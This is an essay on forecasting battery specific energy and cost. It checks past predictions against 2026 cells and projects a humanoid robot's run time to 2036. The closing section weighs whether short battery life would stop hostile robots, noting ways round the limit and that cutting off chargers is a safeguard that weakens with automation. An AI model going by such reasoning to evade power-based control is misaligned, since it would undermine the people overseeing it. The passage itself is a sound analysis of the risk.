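Forecasters can ask experts instead of relying on trends, and for a long time most did. In *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, a 2025 review in *Nature Energy*, Trancik, Baker and colleagues report that models based on past data did better than experts in the first direct comparisons. They want larger tests before anyone treats this as settled. One possible explanation is that experts are too pessimistic, because they know every obstacle and find it hard to picture how small gains accumulate.

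Battery prices fit that explanation. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many projections for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic. But Trancik and colleagues note that forecasters have been too optimistic about nuclear power and carbon capture, so it would be wrong to make every expert's forecast more optimistic.

A battery chemistry that nobody sells yet has no trend to extend. Trancik and colleagues argue that forecasters should sometimes admit they can't give reliable numbers, and that investors should then spread their money across the options. That seems right for lithium–air. For a technology closer to production, such as solid-state cells, experts can still help by answering an easier question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's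 parts were and how much customization they needed, then matched the answers to learning rates of similar technologies. For solar and wind power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

### Past forecasts and the cells of 2026

Several well-known forecasts about stored energy are now old enough to check. The working message of a 2009 symposium at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California was that no fundamental scientific obstacle prevented batteries from storing ten times as much energy per kilogram. In 2014, former US energy secretary Steven Chu saw "a reasonable chance" that a couple of new approaches would double or triple energy density and lower the cost, according to Physics Today's *Can battery technology advance rapidly to “transform the prosperity of the world”?* (2014).

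In an excerpt from *The Singularity Is Near* (Press and Appearances, *Ray Kurzweil on future energy*, 2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil relays a bolder hope from the chemist Richard Smalley, whose vision of nanotechnology included batteries and supercapacitors that store 10 to 100 times as much energy. Woo and Magee (2018), in *Forecasting the value of battery electric vehicles*, extended the trend from 250 Wh/kg in 2016, assuming growth of 5% a year.

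The table compares these forecasts with the long-life silicon cell (315 Wh/kg), the best cells on sale (450 Wh/kg), and the laboratory record (711 Wh/kg). The starting value for 2014 is interpolated.

| Forecast | Starting point (Wh/kg) | Forecast growth | Long-life cell | Best on sale | Laboratory record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley, reported by Kurzweil, 2005 | 190 | 10 to 100 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.7 times |
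| IBM Almaden symposium, 2009 | 210 | 10 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 3.4 times |
| Chu, 2014 | 230 | 2 to 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.1 times |
| Woo and Magee, 2016 to 2026 | 250 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |

The Almaden message was true as a statement about chemistry, since 2,100 Wh/kg is below the lithium–oxygen ceiling of 3,457 Wh/kg, but it soon proved a poor guide to what engineers would build. Schlachter wrote for APS that the optimism had "all but vanished" by the 2012 conference in the same series. Thomas Greszler, who managed cell design at a General Motors laboratory, said there that the company was not investing in lithium–air or lithium–sulphur because it saw no substantial benefit for cars in the foreseeable future. Fourteen years later neither chemistry is in a mass-market car, so he was right. An IBM group had been more careful in 2010, comparing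 the move to lithium–air with the 35 years that lithium-ion had needed to start entering cars. On that timescale, 2045 would be a fair date to judge lithium–air.

Chu's forecast did better. The best cells on sale have almost exactly doubled the 2014 figure, though they last only 125 to 150 cycles. Cells that store three times as much exist only in laboratories. The price halved between 2014 and 2018 alone (Our World in Data, 2025). Chu gave no date and spoke only of a reasonable chance, so no single outcome could have proved him wrong. His estimate of routine progress, 5% to 10% a year, is easier to check and was too high. Long-life cells have improved by about 2.6% a year since 2014, and only short-lived ones have reached nearly 6%.

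Mims took the opposite side in 2014, writing that breakthroughs in energy storage weren't coming in the foreseeable future. His estimate of a few percent improvement in a good year was right for durable cells. He was probably right about breakthroughs too, since silicon anodes, which might count as one, improved the lithium-ion cell instead of replacing it. But he didn't discuss grid storage, where price matters most. In *Energy Storage Gets Exponentially Cheaper Too*, Naam points to an exponential fall in price that had already lasted more than 20 years.

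Mims also scoffed at battery-powered delivery drones. Companies such as Zipline and Wing now fly them commercially. The drones didn't need a battery breakthrough because delivery flights are short.

Schlachter made a similar mistake about cars. He calculated that a battery would need about 2,600 Wh/kg, a fifth of petrol's energy per kilogram, to give a car the same range. He doubted that electric cars would replace the main American family car in the foreseeable future. His forecast for weight was sound, as cells still hold only about a tenth of the energy per kilogram he thought necessary. But price also mattered, and as it fell, carmakers were able to get round the problem by installing several hundred kilograms of battery.

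### Kurzweil on energy storage

Kurzweil applied the logic of computing to energy. In 2005 he wrote that all technologies, including energy, would essentially become information technologies, and he expected new growth curves in energy storage by the 2020s. He predicted that fuel cells would be the new way to store energy and mentioned NEC's plan for laptop fuel cells that would run for up to forty hours.

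In 2008 he was confident that people would soon store solar energy in "nanoengineered fuel cells" for less than the cost of fossil fuels (The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*). He said in the same article that nanotechnology's capability was doubling about every year. At that rate, a battery that held 200 Wh/kg in 2008 would have passed the lithium–fluorine ceiling in about five years.

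Press and Appearances' *SAE World Congress, futurist predicts massive EV change with microscopic fuel cells* (2015) reports that he said batteries had made modest but not exponential progress, and that the nanotechnology to change this was 10 to 15 years away. That would be between 2025 and 2030. Laptops and solar farms still use lithium-ion batteries, and packing millions of microscopic fuel cells into a small space remains an idea.

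His record on solar power is much better. After the International Energy Agency found solar power consistently cheaper than new coal or gas plants in most countries, Colvin (2020) credited him with having predicted such low costs more than a decade earlier. He was roughly right that storage would get much cheaper, but wrong about which device would achieve this. The hundredfold gain in energy density that he repeated from Smalley was impossible for batteries, because it would have taken the best battery of 2005 to 19,000 Wh/kg, three times the lithium–fluorine ceiling. Supercapacitors stored about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as batteries, so the same gain would only have brought them to the level of batteries.

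In a 2024 essay that Bownds (2024) quotes, Kurzweil called progress in storage "achingly slow" and expected AI to speed it up by searching through billions of chemistries. It is too early to judge that forecast.

Woo and Magee's trend was closer to the outcome than the hopes for a tenfold gain. Their rate of 5% a year gives 407 Wh/kg in 2026, 29% more than the long-life cell holds. That gap is about one typical error by Farmer and Lafond's method. They also expected prices to improve by 10% a year from $300 per kWh, which gives about $105 to $110. Electric car packs cost $104 per kWh in 2026, or somewhat less in 2016 dollars.

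A forecast can have good battery inputs and still reach an unreliable conclusion because it holds something else constant. The study's main conclusion was that compact electric cars would offer buyers less than petrol cars until well beyond 2050. In its model, the time spent recharging cost the driver of a 2016 Nissan Leaf over $5,000 a year, more than the car's loss in value. The model assumed five hours for a full charge and held charging times fixed until 2050, except in one test that varied them by 15%. Fast chargers have since cut charging times by far more than that.

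### A humanoid's run time in 2036

Suppose a humanoid robot runs for two hours in 2026 on a pack of 280 Wh/kg cells. If the pack's weight and the robot's power draw stay the same, run time grows in proportion to the cells' specific energy. The table shows run time after ten years at three rates of improvement in specific energy. It also shows run time after a single jump to 500 Wh/kg, and with a cell that reaches 700 Wh/kg. That last figure is about three quarters of the ceiling for a lithium-rich cathode with lithium metal. The record laboratory cell reached about the same fraction of its own ceiling.

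| Assumption | Cells (Wh/kg) | Run time | Run time at half the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year for ten years | 376 | 2.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 5% a year for ten years | 456 | 3.3 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 8% a year for ten years | 604 | 4.3 hours | 8.6 hours |
| One step to 500 Wh/kg | 500 | 3.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Three quarters of the ceiling | 700 | 5.0 hours | 10 hours |

The best single estimate of run time is about three hours, based on the 4% rate at the upper end of the range for durable cells. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a two-in-three chance that the run time will be between 2.3 and 3.8 hours. The result in the 8% row is unlikely, with perhaps a one-in-fifteen chance, unless AI speeds up battery research.

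An eight-hour run time requires four times as much energy. At 3%, 5% and 8% a year, that increase would take about 47, 28 and 18 years, but cells would reach their theoretical limit first. They would have to store 1,120 Wh/kg, which is more than a nickel-rich or lithium-rich cathode with lithium metal could hold even if the cell were pure active material. Running for a full shift through better cells alone therefore requires a different chemistry, such as sulphur.

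If the robot's power is halved, the cells only have to double, to 560 Wh/kg, which takes 23, 14 or 9 years depending on how fast cells improve. For the 1,200-watt humanoid, halving the power means saving 600 watts. That is six times what its computer uses, so nearly all of the saving must come from the legs, motors and cooling. This saving is the most important part of the forecast and also the most uncertain, because there is no long record of humanoid power use to extrapolate from.

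### Common errors

Applying a chip's trend to the whole machine overstates how long future robots will run. Computing uses so little of the humanoid's power that even a chip that used no energy would extend its run time from two hours to less than 2.2. If run time instead grew by 24% a year, like the efficiency of computers, it would reach 17 hours in 2036. Chips are also an unusual starting point for a general rule. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), which used patents to estimate how fast nearly all technologies improve, found that software dominates the fastest group.

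People also overestimate gains in run time by comparing laboratory cells with finished packs, which carry weight besides their cells. The record cell stores 711 Wh/kg. If cells make up three quarters of a pack's weight, a pack of these cells would store about 530 Wh/kg. The pack in today's robot might store 210 Wh/kg and run it for about two hours, so the new pack would run it for about five. Comparing the record cell directly with today's pack gives a 3.4-fold increase, to nearly seven hours.

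A less obvious error is to count the same progress twice. The historical trend already includes past jumps such as new cathodes and silicon anodes, so a forecast should use either the trend or a specific breakthrough. Someone who assumes a breakthrough from 280 to 500 Wh/kg and also applies 5% annual growth for ten years gets 814 Wh/kg, which is above the 720 Wh/kg ceiling for nickel-rich cathodes.

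When predicting prices, forecasters can apply a learning rate too broadly, for example to a whole Megapack when it holds only for the battery packs inside. *The structure of technological learning* found this problem in forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. The same learning rate gave quite different costs depending on which parts, regions and designs forecasters applied it to.

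### Would batteries stop hostile robots?

Big Think argues, half in jest, that batteries will prevent a future like the one in the film *The Terminator*. Killer robots "won't last long before they need to recharge", and this will stay true because battery progress is slow.

The argument is sound for a robot far from any power source. In the long walk and the first Beijing race, humanoids covered about 5 km per battery. A robot that has to return to its charger could go only about 2.5 km away, and a 50% better battery would extend that to less than 4 km. Solar panels wouldn't remove this limit either. A square metre of panel that collects 1 kWh on a sunny day would power the 1,200-watt humanoid for 50 minutes.

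But the conclusion also depends on the robot being unable to get more energy, and in a town or factory it usually can. Robots there can swap packs, recharge or take turns working, so slow progress in specific energy hardly matters.

Some dangerous machines don't need a long run time. A drone on a one-way flight needs only enough energy to arrive. A robot with a 2 kWh battery could wait for nearly three months with almost everything switched off, drawing 1 watt. A machine built for outdoor use could run on petrol instead of a battery.

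The argument doesn't apply to AI that runs in a data centre. Such a system draws its power from the grid rather than carrying it, so any harm it could do through networks or by persuading people doesn't depend on the specific energy of lithium cells.

Short run time makes a robot easier to stop, since a humanoid that must recharge every two or three hours will shut down within hours if people cut off its chargers and spare packs. This safeguard depends on who controls the power supply, and it weakens as owners install more automatic chargers and swapping stations.
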